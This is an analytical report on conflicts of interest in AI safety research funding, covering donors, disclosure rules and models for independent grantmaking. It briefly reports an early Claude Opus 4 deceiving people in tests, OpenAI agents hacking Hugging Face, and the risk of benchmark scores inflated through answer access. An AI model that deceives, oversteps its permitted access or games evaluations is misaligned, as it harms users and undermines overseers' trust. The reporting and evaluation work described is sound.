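Senior people move between funders and companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025), and now works at Anthropic. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

None of this shows that the hope of a job changes anyone's research. Someone who wants to work at Anthropic might choose problems that Anthropic cares about, but solving those problems may also do the most good. Researchers may also want jobs outside AI companies. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says that philanthropy trains people whom regulators could later hire. A study could test for steering by comparing MATS fellows who had company mentors with fellows who had similar interests but nonprofit mentors. If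 the first group later wrote less about companies' failings, that would be meaningful evidence of steering, particularly if the gap was widest among those who applied for company jobs.

The evidence on reluctance to criticise is just as thin. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors from the AI industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that share their interests. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient Giving of not funding the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient Giving may instead think that PauseAI's campaign is unlikely to work. Outsiders cannot tell from a rejection which reason was behind it, and a group that expects to be rejected may change its plans before applying.

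### The FrontierMath benchmark

The best-documented dispute over an AI company's money in this field concerns FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, published it in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems, and the best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch AI disclosed in a revision of its paper that OpenAI had supported the benchmark.

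Carina Hong, then a doctoral student at Stanford, said that six of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's special access, and that most weren't sure they would have contributed if they had. Some would presumably have objected to helping one company, and others might have wanted a higher fee.

Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, responded in January 2025 that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors, and promised clearer information in future projects.

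Epoch AI said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see all of the problems and their solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was holding back as a check. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Even without training on the problems, a company could use the answers to choose between versions of a model, which would inflate its score.

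In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and reported a score of about 10%. This isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was a different version, OpenAI had probably let its own run for longer, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. Epoch AI published the result even though it embarrassed OpenAI, a paying customer.

OpenAI was paying for a product rather than making a gift, and buyers often own what they commission and ask for confidentiality. The case therefore provides little evidence about how philanthropy affects research. But it shows that a nonprofit with a reputation for independence can accept terms that require it to withhold information from its own contributors, and that it may regret those terms only after the public learns of them. A grant agreement could contain the same terms.

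### Donors whose wealth is AI company stock

Most of the money for AI safety research comes from private donors, some of whom made their fortunes at AI companies or by investing in them. The table shows estimates from *AI safety funder bulletin* for some of the larger funders and lists their main sources of money.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
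| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Facebook fortune |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | The donors it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | OpenAI stock |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn, who helped to build Skype and was an early investor in Anthropic |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google |

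According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and training in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about 35 times what the AI Safety Fund raised in total. If any donor is steering the field, it is more likely to be Coefficient Giving than the companies' own grant programmes.

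Facebook's parent company now develops AI models, although Moskovitz and Tuna may have sold much of their stock since it went public in 2012. Moskovitz also invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a weak and largely AI-written source, the couple moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. If so, they no longer stand to profit personally from that stake, but they would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

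Anthropic's staff could soon give far more. All seven co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer estimates that the pledges are worth about $5.4 billion each, or $37.8 billion together, at the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. That is more than five times the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving and its predecessors have given away. The pledges aren't binding, and much of the money may go to other causes, such as malaria.

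Much of this wealth will stay in shares until Anthropic and OpenAI go public. In September 2026, both planned to do so by the end of the year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Berger told Smith that the listings could add roughly $40 billion a year to US philanthropy, an estimate that assumes donors spend 10% of their assets annually.

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, is more doubtful. At an event recorded in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he said that wealthy donors have historically given away about 1% to 1.5% of their assets a year. On assets of $400 billion, Berger's rough estimate, that would be $4 billion to $6 billion a year. Even if only a tenth of the lower figure went to AI safety, the field would gain $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025.

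Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on what AI companies are worth. This may soon be accurate, but it is an overstatement today because Coefficient Giving's money still comes mostly from Facebook. Suppose a donor holds $20 billion in AI company stock and gives away 5% of it a year, or $1 billion. If a strict new law cut the stock's value by a fifth, the donor would have $200 million less to give each year, so grantees who supported the law would be arguing for a cut in their own field's funding.

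The incentive is weak for any one researcher, because a single paper rarely moves a share price. It is stronger for a donor deciding whether to fund a campaign for that law. But donors can defend holding the stock by arguing that it gains value when AI advances quickly, which is when safety research is most urgent.

Groups that grow in anticipation of this money are also taking a financial risk. Coefficient Giving says it is expanding its grantees partly so they can use new donors' money well. It has recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022, charities in the field that had counted on its foundation's grants lost them or had to give money back. Anthropic has real products and revenue, so a fall in its value would probably mean fewer new grants rather than demands to return old ones.

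**Like-minded donors.** Anthropic's employees can shift the field without coordinating. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in the company, so many will fund similar groups. The post offers no data, but it treats its claim as testable and acknowledges that drug company employees often donate to groups that criticise the industry.

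The problem is most direct when AI company employees donate to the groups that check their employer's work. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets rules for managing the risks of its models. The policy recommends outside reviews by organizations with no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, has pointed out that employees could become a major source of donations to the nonprofits best placed to do those reviews. A reviewer could therefore own no Anthropic stock but still depend on donations from people who do. METR, a leading evaluator, refuses donations from AI companies and their executives, but Transformer found that several other safety groups had published no policy on gifts from AI company employees.

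Tallinn's giving is good evidence that owning AI stock doesn't always make a donor protective of AI companies. Despite the investment in Anthropic, Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, all of which could cost AI companies money. But the fund is small compared with Coefficient Giving, and one donor's choices don't predict what thousands of Anthropic employees will do.

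Coefficient Giving influences the field by finding most of its grants through its own research instead of open applications. This influence doesn't depend on any wish to protect Anthropic, and Berger told Smith that the organization is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls for proposals so that staff could spend more time recruiting people to fill gaps they had identified themselves. That may well produce better projects, but it gives researchers with unfamiliar ideas fewer ways to get funding.

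In 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that too much of the field's funding came from it and that other donors could correct its "blind spots". For example, it had been slow to increase its technical safety funding, and its main donors decline some grants that its staff consider excellent. It also reported that many of its top grantees don't want any one donor to supply most of their budget. New money from Anthropic's staff would help with these problems only if those staff chose grants themselves instead of following Coefficient Giving's advice.

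### Access, expertise and published criticism

AI companies have a strong reply to critics of their role in safety research: much of the work would be impossible without them. Over several days in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit lab, as one of two main outside groups to analyse the incident. Outsiders could not have analysed it well without OpenAI's cooperation, and few people outside the companies had the skills to do so.

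But researchers who need access to a company's models don't necessarily need its money. OpenAI cooperated with Redwood, while Coefficient Giving supplied much of Redwood's budget, including a $36 million grant in November 2025. The same arrangement could work for many other projects that need a company's models. Theoretical work often needs no special access, and OpenAI says that AI companies have no advantage in many kinds of alignment research. For that work, the best argument for company grants is that they pay for good projects that would otherwise go unfunded, as OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project seems to have done.

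Groups that take company money sometimes publish unwelcome findings. Epoch AI's lower score for o3 is one example. Apollo Research, which has a grant from the AI Safety Fund, also criticized a model made by one of the fund's contributors, Anthropic. Apollo tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because it deceived people too readily in tests. Anthropic published that advice in its May 2025 report on the model, after it had trained a later version for release. This kind of criticism can help companies fix a product before customers find the problem. A finding that a company should stop selling a profitable model would be a harder test of a grantee's independence.

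Private donors' grantees can be critical too. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, published Elmore's accusation against Coefficient Giving and disclosed the funding in the same article. These examples show that funded groups can criticise their donors and keep working, but not how many others decided against it. A confidential survey of safety researchers could measure how many say they have ever dropped or softened a criticism of a funder, and compare those who depend on one donor with those who have several.

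## What disclosure can and cannot do

Disclosure is the mildest safeguard against donor influence, because the company still gives, the grantee still accepts, and the audience decides how far to trust the result. US law already requires a lot of disclosure, but much of the information comes out too late to affect a decision, and some never comes out.

### Following one grant

Suppose an AI company donates $400,000 to a think tank in January 2027. In April, one of the think tank's researchers testifies to a committee of the House of Representatives against a bill that would make AI companies liable for harm their models cause. The committee votes on the bill in June. The table shows where the public could look for a record of the donation.

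| Record | What it would show | When |
|---|---|---|
| The donor's tax return, if the company gave through a foundation or charity | The think tank's name, the amount and a short purpose | May to November 2028 |
| The think tank's tax return | Total donations, without the company's name | May to November 2028 |
| The company's lobbying reports | Whether it lobbied on the bill and its total lobbying costs, but not its position or the grant | 20 April and 20 July 2027 |
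| The House witness form | Related federal grants and foreign government money, but not company gifts | By the day after the hearing |
| A journal article by the researcher | Funding and competing interests, if the authors declare them | On publication |
| The think tank's website | Whatever the think tank chooses | Any time, or never |

The tax dates assume that both organisations' years end in December. Returns are then due in May, and charities can get an automatic six-month extension. The OpenAI Foundation's return for 2025 reached the press on 1 December 2026, so anyone relying on it waited nearly two years to learn of a grant made in January 2025.

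No public tax record would connect the company to the think tank if it gave the money directly or through a social welfare group, a route that Bombardini and Trebbi describe as untraceable.

The think tank might also correctly report no lobbying. The federal disclosure law does not count testimony to a congressional committee as a lobbying contact, and tax law exempts technical advice that a committee requests in writing. The Senate has no chamber-wide equivalent of the House form, and state legislatures set their own rules. By the June vote, a careful reader could know that the company had lobbied on the bill, but would learn about the grant only if the think tank or a journalist revealed it.

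Journalists sometimes reveal funding that recipients don't disclose. Bertrand and colleagues recount that when AT&T wanted to buy T-Mobile, a Louisiana homeless shelter and the gay rights group GLAAD both wrote to the federal regulator in support. AT&T's foundation had given money to both, and neither letter mentioned it. GLAAD's president and six board members resigned after the funding made headlines.

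Even a prompt and complete record would leave out the donor's reasons. A leaked Mobil Foundation document gave a justification for each of the foundation's 1994 grants, usually in a paragraph headed "Benefits to Mobil", and some of those benefits concerned regulation. When Peabody Coal stopped funding the NAACP's St Louis branch after the branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency, the company explained, "We only give money to our friends". A tax return would have shown that the grants stopped but not the company's reason for stopping them.

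### How far an official should discount a grantee's comment

The 2018 version of the study of regulatory comments included a simple model of the harm secrecy can do. In the model, as Bertrand and colleagues later summarised it, a company pays only nonprofits that already agree with it. An example with invented numbers shows how much officials can lose by not knowing about such grants.

A proposed rule would bring benefits worth $70 million but would cost a nonprofit's members some amount *h*. The nonprofit knows *h*. The agency knows only that it is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 million. Detailed comments are expensive, so the nonprofit objects only if *h* is above some threshold *k*. The average harm behind an objection, in millions of dollars, is then

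$$E[h\mid \text{objection}]=\frac{k+100}{2}$$

Without outside money, the threshold is $60 million. An objection therefore implies an average harm of $80 million, and the agency should withdraw the rule. If a company helps with the cost of commenting, the threshold might fall to $20 million and the average harm to $60 million. The agency should then keep the rule, but if it doesn't know about the grant, it will still infer $80 million and withdraw it.

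The right discount here is $20 million, or a quarter. An objection that the company had bought outright would deserve no weight at all.

| Situation | What the agency does | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No grant | Withdraws the rule if the nonprofit objects | $24 million |
| Secret grant | Withdraws the rule if the nonprofit objects | $12 million |
| Disclosed grant | Keeps the rule in any case | $20 million |

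Disclosure recovers $8 million of the $12 million lost to secrecy. It can't recover the other $4 million because the agency no longer knows whether an objection reflects a harm of $25 million or $90 million. The nonprofit could fix that by supplying evidence officials can check, such as its members' accounts.

A disclosed grant can leave the agency better informed than no grant. If the nonprofit could never afford to comment on its own, the agency would always keep the rule and the expected benefit would be $20 million. A grant that let the nonprofit object to harms above $60 million would raise the expected benefit to $24 million.

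Secrecy also hurts groups that take no company money. Suppose the agency knows that half of the nonprofits have company grants but not which ones. Funded groups object twice as often as unfunded ones, so they account for two thirds of objections, and the average harm behind an objection is about $67 million. The agency would keep the rule even when an unfunded group objected, although it should have listened to that group.

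Disclosure works this well only if the agency knows how much difference the money made. If the grant lowered the threshold only to $55 million, the average harm would be $77.5 million and the agency should still withdraw the rule. A line saying that a company "supports" the think tank doesn't let anyone tell these cases apart. Disclosing the grant's amount, date and share of the think tank's budget would help.

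### What happens when people learn about the money

Some evidence suggests that transparency changes what grantees do. *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the study of directors shared between companies and charities, found that policies to make nonprofits more transparent helped restrain charities that would otherwise lobby for companies in the hope of funding. The finding is encouraging because it concerns conduct rather than survey answers. But the study measured lobbying, and a charity that feels watched could turn to testimony or research reports, which often don't count as lobbying.

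The most detailed evidence on how readers respond to disclosure comes from an experiment about economics papers. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) surveyed economists and a representative sample of Americans. Participants read short descriptions of research findings and rated how much they believed each one. They then saw a randomly assigned disclosure about the author or the data and reported how it changed their view. Trust fell by 28% on average, but the size of the drop varied widely with the type of conflict.

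| What participants learned | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The author received a $10,000 consulting fee | −37% |
| The author received a $1 million consulting fee | −44% |
| The data were private | −20% |
| The data were private and the result suited their owner | −27% |
| The owner of the data could review the paper | −52% |
| The owner of the data had waived that right | +12% |

A fee 100 times as large reduced trust in the author by only seven more percentage points, while the right to review the paper mattered more than either fee. This is relevant to AI companies, which often supply data or model access along with money. A statement that names the company but omits the terms leaves out what readers care about most. Disclosure can also help an honest arrangement, as the last row shows.

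Barrios and colleagues then estimated how much less a conflicted paper is worth than an identical paper without a conflict. The gap is larger than 28%, because readers already suspect that some papers have conflicts and trust all of them a little less. Let a clean paper be worth 1 and a conflicted one *v*, let *f* be the share of papers that readers expect to have conflicts, and let *r* be the fall in trust on learning of one. Before the disclosure, a paper is worth 1 − *f* + *fv* to the reader, so

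$$v=(1-r)(1-f+fv)\quad\Rightarrow\quad v=\frac{(1-r)(1-f)}{1-f(1-r)}$$

About 39% of recent papers in the *American Economic Review* had a potential conflict. With *f* = 0.39 and *r* = 0.28, *v* is 0.61, a discount of 39%. The paper's model is more elaborate but gives the same figure. An article in ProMarket questions the model's assumptions, including the expected frequency of conflicts. The discount depends on that frequency. It would be 28% if readers expected no conflicts and 66% if they expected them in 80% of papers.

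People may also react more strongly to a conflict in a survey that has just drawn their attention to it than they would at work. *Do Conflict of Interests Disclosures Work?*, by Barrios and colleagues, examined real medical articles and found that those disclosing ties to drug companies were cited more often, partly because companies seek out better researchers. It also found that disclosure made an article 7% to 16.5% less likely to appear in a list of recommended reading for family doctors, which is a real penalty but well below 39%.

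Since 2014 the US government has published a searchable database of what drug and device companies pay doctors, under the Sunshine Act. The companies have to report names and amounts, so the system is much stronger than anything that covers AI companies' grants. Genevieve Kanter and colleagues evaluated it in 2019 by comparing patients in states where disclosure was new with patients in states that already had similar laws. Publication did not detectably increase the share of patients who knew whether their own doctor had taken payments, but it did make patients trust their doctors less, including doctors who had taken nothing.

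Legislators have staff who can look up a witness, so they may use such records better than patients do. The loss of trust in unpaid doctors is more worrying, because it resembles the situation of the agency in the example, which knows grants are common but not who has them. Economists seem to be in a similar position, since only 2% of those surveyed by Barrios and colleagues thought their profession disclosed its conflicts appropriately.

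### What disclosure leaves in place

Even a complete funding statement doesn't prevent industrial selection, because the company still chooses whose work to fund. In the earlier example of research on chatbots and teenagers, the third cohort published 160 papers on users and 20 on product design. If readers discounted every paper on users by 39%, they would still have the equivalent of 98, compared with 20 on design, and they wouldn't know what the missing design papers would have found.

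A uniform discount would also be unfair to careful researchers. Barrios and colleagues combined reviews of medical research and found that company sponsorship multiplied the odds of a significant result by 22.4 in observational studies but made much less difference in randomised trials. Readers who discounted every study by 39% would discount the trials too much and the observational studies too little.

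A conflict statement also doesn't help when a grantee stays silent, because there is no comment to attach it to. In the 2018 version of their study, Bertrand and colleagues looked for signs that companies pay experts to keep quiet. If that were common, donations should make nonprofits less likely to comment to the agencies they know best. Instead, the positive association between donations and comments was strongest for those agencies. This suggests that paying for silence is not the main pattern, though it can't rule out individual cases.

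Disclosure may even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were high. Those advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have given fair warning feel freer to be biased. *Disclosure*, a 2014 review of the wider evidence by Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, concluded that disclosure often has more effect on the people making it than on their audience, and that this effect can be good or bad.

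A think tank has more to lose by giving dishonest advice than a volunteer in the coin-jar experiment. *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a follow-up to that experiment, points out that outside the laboratory, dishonest people usually risk losing future work. But reputation protects the audience less when the advice is hard to judge afterwards, as predictions about an AI bill often are.

### Proposals for journals, reviewers and funders

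Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose several changes to make disclosure in technology research more reliable:

- Journals should ask authors, reviewers and editors about conflicts several times during publication, and say clearly that past funding, collaboration and special access to data count.
- Journals should share a database of conflicts, check past papers for undisclosed ties and penalise failures to disclose. Authors would face mandatory retraction, and reviewers could lose their place in the reviewer pool.
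- Company experiments on people should need approval from an independent ethics board, as academic ones do, perhaps with advance registration. This would show how many studies companies start but never publish.
- Reviewers should consider whether a company saw the results before deciding to go ahead with a collaboration.
- Public funders should use disclosures to direct money towards independent researchers, and journalists should routinely ask scientists about company funding.

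Repeated disclosure prompts take little effort and address a confusion among some authors in this field, who report company funding and then declare no competing interests. A shared database would help authors who forget past funding. Mandatory retraction seems too harsh for someone who forgets a small award from four years ago, and it would remove sound findings from the record. A prominent correction would usually be enough, with retraction reserved for authors who hid a tie that could have changed how reviewers judged the work.

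The question about early access to results covers information that funding statements omit. During a study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academic scientists, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content on its platforms. Reviewers did not know about these measures. Even if the papers had disclosed all of Meta's funding, readers could still have been unaware that the platforms were not operating normally.

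### A conflict statement in practice

AI policy papers often appear outside journals, so their authors can decide how much to reveal. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, chose to reveal a lot. The paper recommends ways to protect AI systems, and several of its authors work for companies that could profit from the advice. Its conflict statement covers the following:

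- **Jobs and shares.** Three authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI companies and governments. Two of them co-founded it and own shares. A fourth author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents.
- **Recommendations that could pay.** Irregular could gain from the proposed standards for security testing, audit protocols, public-private partnerships and wider security standards. Watertight AI could gain from the chapter on AI agents, including its proposals on risk management and permissions.
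- **Influence on the method.** Irregular's researchers helped to design the interviews and the expert workshop behind the rankings, and to write and review the sections.
- **Independent review.** RAND, the research institute that employs several of the other authors, arranged peer review by people with no financial interest in the outcome. They read the conflict statement first. RAND asked them whether the method could favour the conflicted authors and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

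The second and third items make this statement unusually useful. Most statements name only an employer, so readers have to work out what that employer would gain. With this one, a reader can treat the proposal for audit protocols, which ranked seventh for importance, with more caution than the proposal for tamper-proof hardware.

The statement still does not discuss what Palo Alto Networks, a large cybersecurity company that employs another author, might gain. It also does not list grants to the authors' employers, such as Coefficient Giving's grants to Redwood Research. Gekker and colleagues also cite research showing that reviewers are more critical when they know about conflicts, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2019 randomised trial at a medical journal, telling reviewers about authors' conflicts had no detectable effect on their ratings. Asking reviewers specific questions, as RAND did,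 may work better than only telling them about conflicts.

### Donor privacy

Some donors have good reasons to stay anonymous. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Policy Philanthropy and Its Key Role in Civil Society* argues that the First Amendment protects private giving, and that donors to policy groups have helped causes such as the abolition of slavery and the civil rights movement. It also complains that people use the label "dark money" for gifts they disagree with. Philanthropy Roundtable speaks for donors, so it has a stake in the question, but disclosure can put people at risk. In the 1950s Alabama demanded the NAACP's membership list, and the Supreme Court refused to let the state have it because members had faced threats and lost jobs.

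In 2021 the Court went further in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, striking down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the attorney general in confidence. The state had accidentally put many of the confidential forms online. Philanthropy Roundtable's *What Social Science Tells Us About Forced Donor Disclosure* argues that the benefits of compulsory disclosure fall far short of what its supporters claim, but acknowledges that there is less research on the costs.

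The argument for donor privacy is much stronger for individuals than for companies. People may risk losing their jobs or homes when their donations become public, but a large AI company that funds a think tank doesn't face those risks. Requiring think tanks to name all their donors, however, would also expose people who give to the companies' critics. After OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, some of those donors may reasonably want privacy.

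A narrower rule could deal with most of this. It could require witnesses and organisations that comment on regulations to name any donor with a direct financial stake in the bill or rule, plus any donor that supplied more than, say, 10% of their budget in the past three years. The first test would cover the $400,000 grant even if it went to a very large think tank. The second would cover a foundation that funds much of a group's campaign against AI companies but doesn't stand to profit from it. Small donors would keep their privacy, and officials would get the names with the testimony or comment. Courts would probably accept such a rule more readily than California's, which collected the names of major donors from tens of thousands of charities and rarely used them.

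Raymond Fisman, summarising the work of Bertrand and colleagues, argues for telling regulators about ties between commenters instead of banning the gifts. A ban would require proving the donor's intentions, and it might deprive officials of useful information, since a company's ability to assemble a broad coalition can be a sign that its position has merit.

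## Separating the money from the choice of what to fund

Disclosure tells an official who paid for a study, but the company still decides which studies to pay for. A stronger safeguard is to let the company pay while someone else decides what happens to the money. Every grant involves five decisions:

1. How much money to give.
2. Which topics are eligible.
3. Who receives the money.
4. Whether to end the money, for one grantee or for all of them.
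5. What to publish, and when.

When an AI company runs its own grant programme, it makes the first four decisions, and the grant agreement settles the fifth. Giving up only one of these decisions may achieve little. If independent scientists pick the winners but the company accepts only proposals on how teenagers use chatbots, the scientists can't fund a study of how the company designed its chatbot. If the scientists can fund any topic but the company decides each year whether to renew their budget, they have a reason to avoid funding studies that would annoy the company.

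### Tobacco smoke and car exhaust

The tobacco companies' research council let a board of outside scientists choose its ordinary grants, which made the council look independent. But the companies set the budget, and their lawyers picked separate "special projects" that bypassed the board. The council also used contracts to control publication. Freddy Homburger, who exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke for the council, later said it had replaced his grant with a contract for that purpose and then pressed him not to call the animals' tumours cancer. The council closed in the late 1990s under the companies' legal settlements with US states.

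The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which studies air pollution, also takes money from an industry with a stake in its findings. In 1977 Congress made vehicle companies test the health effects of exhaust. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) distrusted each other's science, so in 1980 they set up HEI together. Greenbaum, HEI's former president, describes the arrangement in *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (2022).

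The EPA and the core industry sponsors must agree on HEI's board. The board appoints two scientific committees without consulting either side, one to choose studies by open competition and the other to review the results. Sponsors can suggest priorities for HEI's five-year research plan, but they have no part in choosing, overseeing or reviewing studies. Researchers may publish in journals but must also give HEI a full report of every analysis they performed. HEI publishes all results with a commentary from the review committee. It takes no positions on policy, because its board worries that people would read later results as support for a position HEI had already taken.

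HEI had produced nearly 400 studies and reviews by 2022. In the best-known case, the EPA, industry and Congress all wanted an independent check of two studies that linked air pollution to early death. With access to all the data, HEI's team largely confirmed the findings in 2000, which was bad news for the companies. A later HEI experiment exposed nearly 90 older adults to ozone and found little sign of harm to their hearts, which the companies would have welcomed. Two cases can't prove that HEI is unbiased, but the tobacco council has no comparable record of findings that went against its sponsors' interests.

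HEI's main weakness is that its sponsors still decide how much money it gets. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). A new five-year grant that began in September 2025 is worth $15 million, according to HigherGov, a site that tracks federal awards. EPA funding has therefore fallen from $5 million a year to $3 million, before adjusting for inflation.

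The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* shows that EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.25 million. Industry's share of their combined funding rose from 55% to 70%. A new EPA grant had not yet started, so these figures may exaggerate the change. The EPA also paid $5.1 million for separate research on energy, so it still supplied more than half of HEI's total income. But if the EPA gives $3 million a year to the air pollution programme and industry keeps giving $5.25 million, industry's share will be about 64%, and HEI will find it harder to do without industry's money.

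It helps that many companies share the industry's contribution. Twenty-four car and engine makers were paying into HEI by 1986, according to the GAO's *Air Quality Standards* (1986), so losing any one of them would probably have done limited damage.

### Britain's gambling levy

Until 2025, British gambling companies paid for research, prevention and treatment of gambling harm mainly through voluntary donations. Their licences required a contribution but set no minimum, so a company could comply by giving a token amount. Much of the money went through GambleAware, a charity that had its own trustees but relied on donations the companies could cut. Some researchers refused its grants for that reason.

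A compulsory levy replaced this system in April 2025. Companies pay between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they keep after paying out winnings, and most online operators pay the top rate. The government expected the levy to raise about £100 million a year. Half of the money goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research. UK Research and Innovation, a public funder, awards the research money. A company that keeps £100 million and pays the top rate owes £1.1 million, including £220,000 for research, regardless of what the research finds.

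The levy is too new to judge by the research it has funded, but it removes a company's power to punish a critical researcher by withholding a donation. Ministers can still change the rates, so gambling companies have a reason to lobby them. The switch also forced charities that GambleAware had funded to apply to public bodies instead, and GambleAware announced that it would close.

### Foundations that grew out of companies

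Nonprofit health insurers in California that became for-profit companies in the 1990s had to preserve their charitable assets for the public. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, the conversions created three foundations that the insurers did not govern: the California Health Care Foundation, the California Endowment and the California Wellness Foundation. Each foundation received its money when the insurer converted and later moved it into other investments, so the insurers could not cut the foundations' budgets and the foundations had little financial reason to protect the insurers. All three still make grants.

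The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark has instead kept control of its company, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. The foundation funds its grants from profits and investment income, and in recent years has awarded more than $1 billion a year, much of it for medical research. Critics of OpenAI told the Chronicle that the Danish foundation, by contrast, has a fully independent board and gives large, predictable amounts.

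The Novo Nordisk Foundation is not fully independent of Novo Nordisk. In November 2025, after a dispute over who should sit on the company's board, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company, which he had once run. The foundation's scale and long record are strengths, but its wealth depends heavily on the company, and it funds research on diabetes, which the company's drugs treat.

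The table applies the five decisions to all of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | Amount | Topics | Recipients | Ending the money | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco council | Companies | Council and companies' lawyers | Scientists for ordinary grants, lawyers for special projects | Companies | Researchers under grants, council under some contracts |
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and industry | HEI, after consulting sponsors | HEI's research committee and board | Each sponsor, for its own share | HEI, which publishes all results |
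| UK gambling levy | Government | Public bodies | Public bodies | Government | Researchers, under public grant terms |
| Californian foundations | Fixed at conversion, then investment returns | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation | Grant agreement |
| Novo Nordisk Foundation | Foundation, from profits and investments | Foundation | Foundation | Foundation | Grant agreement |

The last two rows look alike, but the table doesn't show who sits on the foundation's board or what it owns. The OpenAI Foundation would have the same entries as the Novo Nordisk Foundation, although nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors have also sat on OpenAI's board. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle that the Californian deals deliberately avoided such entanglement.

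OpenAI's directors could not copy those deals in full without giving up the foundation's control over the company, including its say over safety. But they could give some of the foundation's shares to a separate grantmaker that has its own board and would gradually sell them. A $10 billion transfer would be about 6% of the foundation's assets and could support $500 million in grants a year at a 5% payout. The foundation would keep its power to appoint the company's directors, because that power comes from a special class of stock. The Eyes on OpenAI coalition is pressing for a more modest change, asking the foundation to diversify its assets in case AI companies lose value.

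### Pooled funds, public programmes and levies for AI

The AI Safety Fund became less independent when the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took over from the fund's outside manager, a change described on the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. There is no sign that the companies wanted the fund to be less independent, but they had no arrangement to keep it under outside management. Even before the change, the fund was to have an advisory committee that included experts from AI companies, according to *AI Frontier Model Forum* on the technology blog Geeky Gadgets.

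Pooling companies' donations makes it harder for one company to reward or punish a grantee, but it doesn't reduce the influence of interests that all the contributors share, such as avoiding strict liability for harm.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a stricter separation for organisations that test AI models. Each leading company would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, and an independent nonprofit would choose and pay the assessors. Assessors who work with a single company would have to rotate after a set period. They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face penalties. The proposal cites Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there.

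Koivula and Tlaie estimate that the formula would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. But capital spending is a poor measure for companies that rent much of their computing power, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. A company could train a leading model on rented chips and owe very little, while the cloud company that bought the chips would pay more. Basing the contribution on revenue or total computing costs would avoid this. The plan is also voluntary, so a company could leave after a bad assessment.

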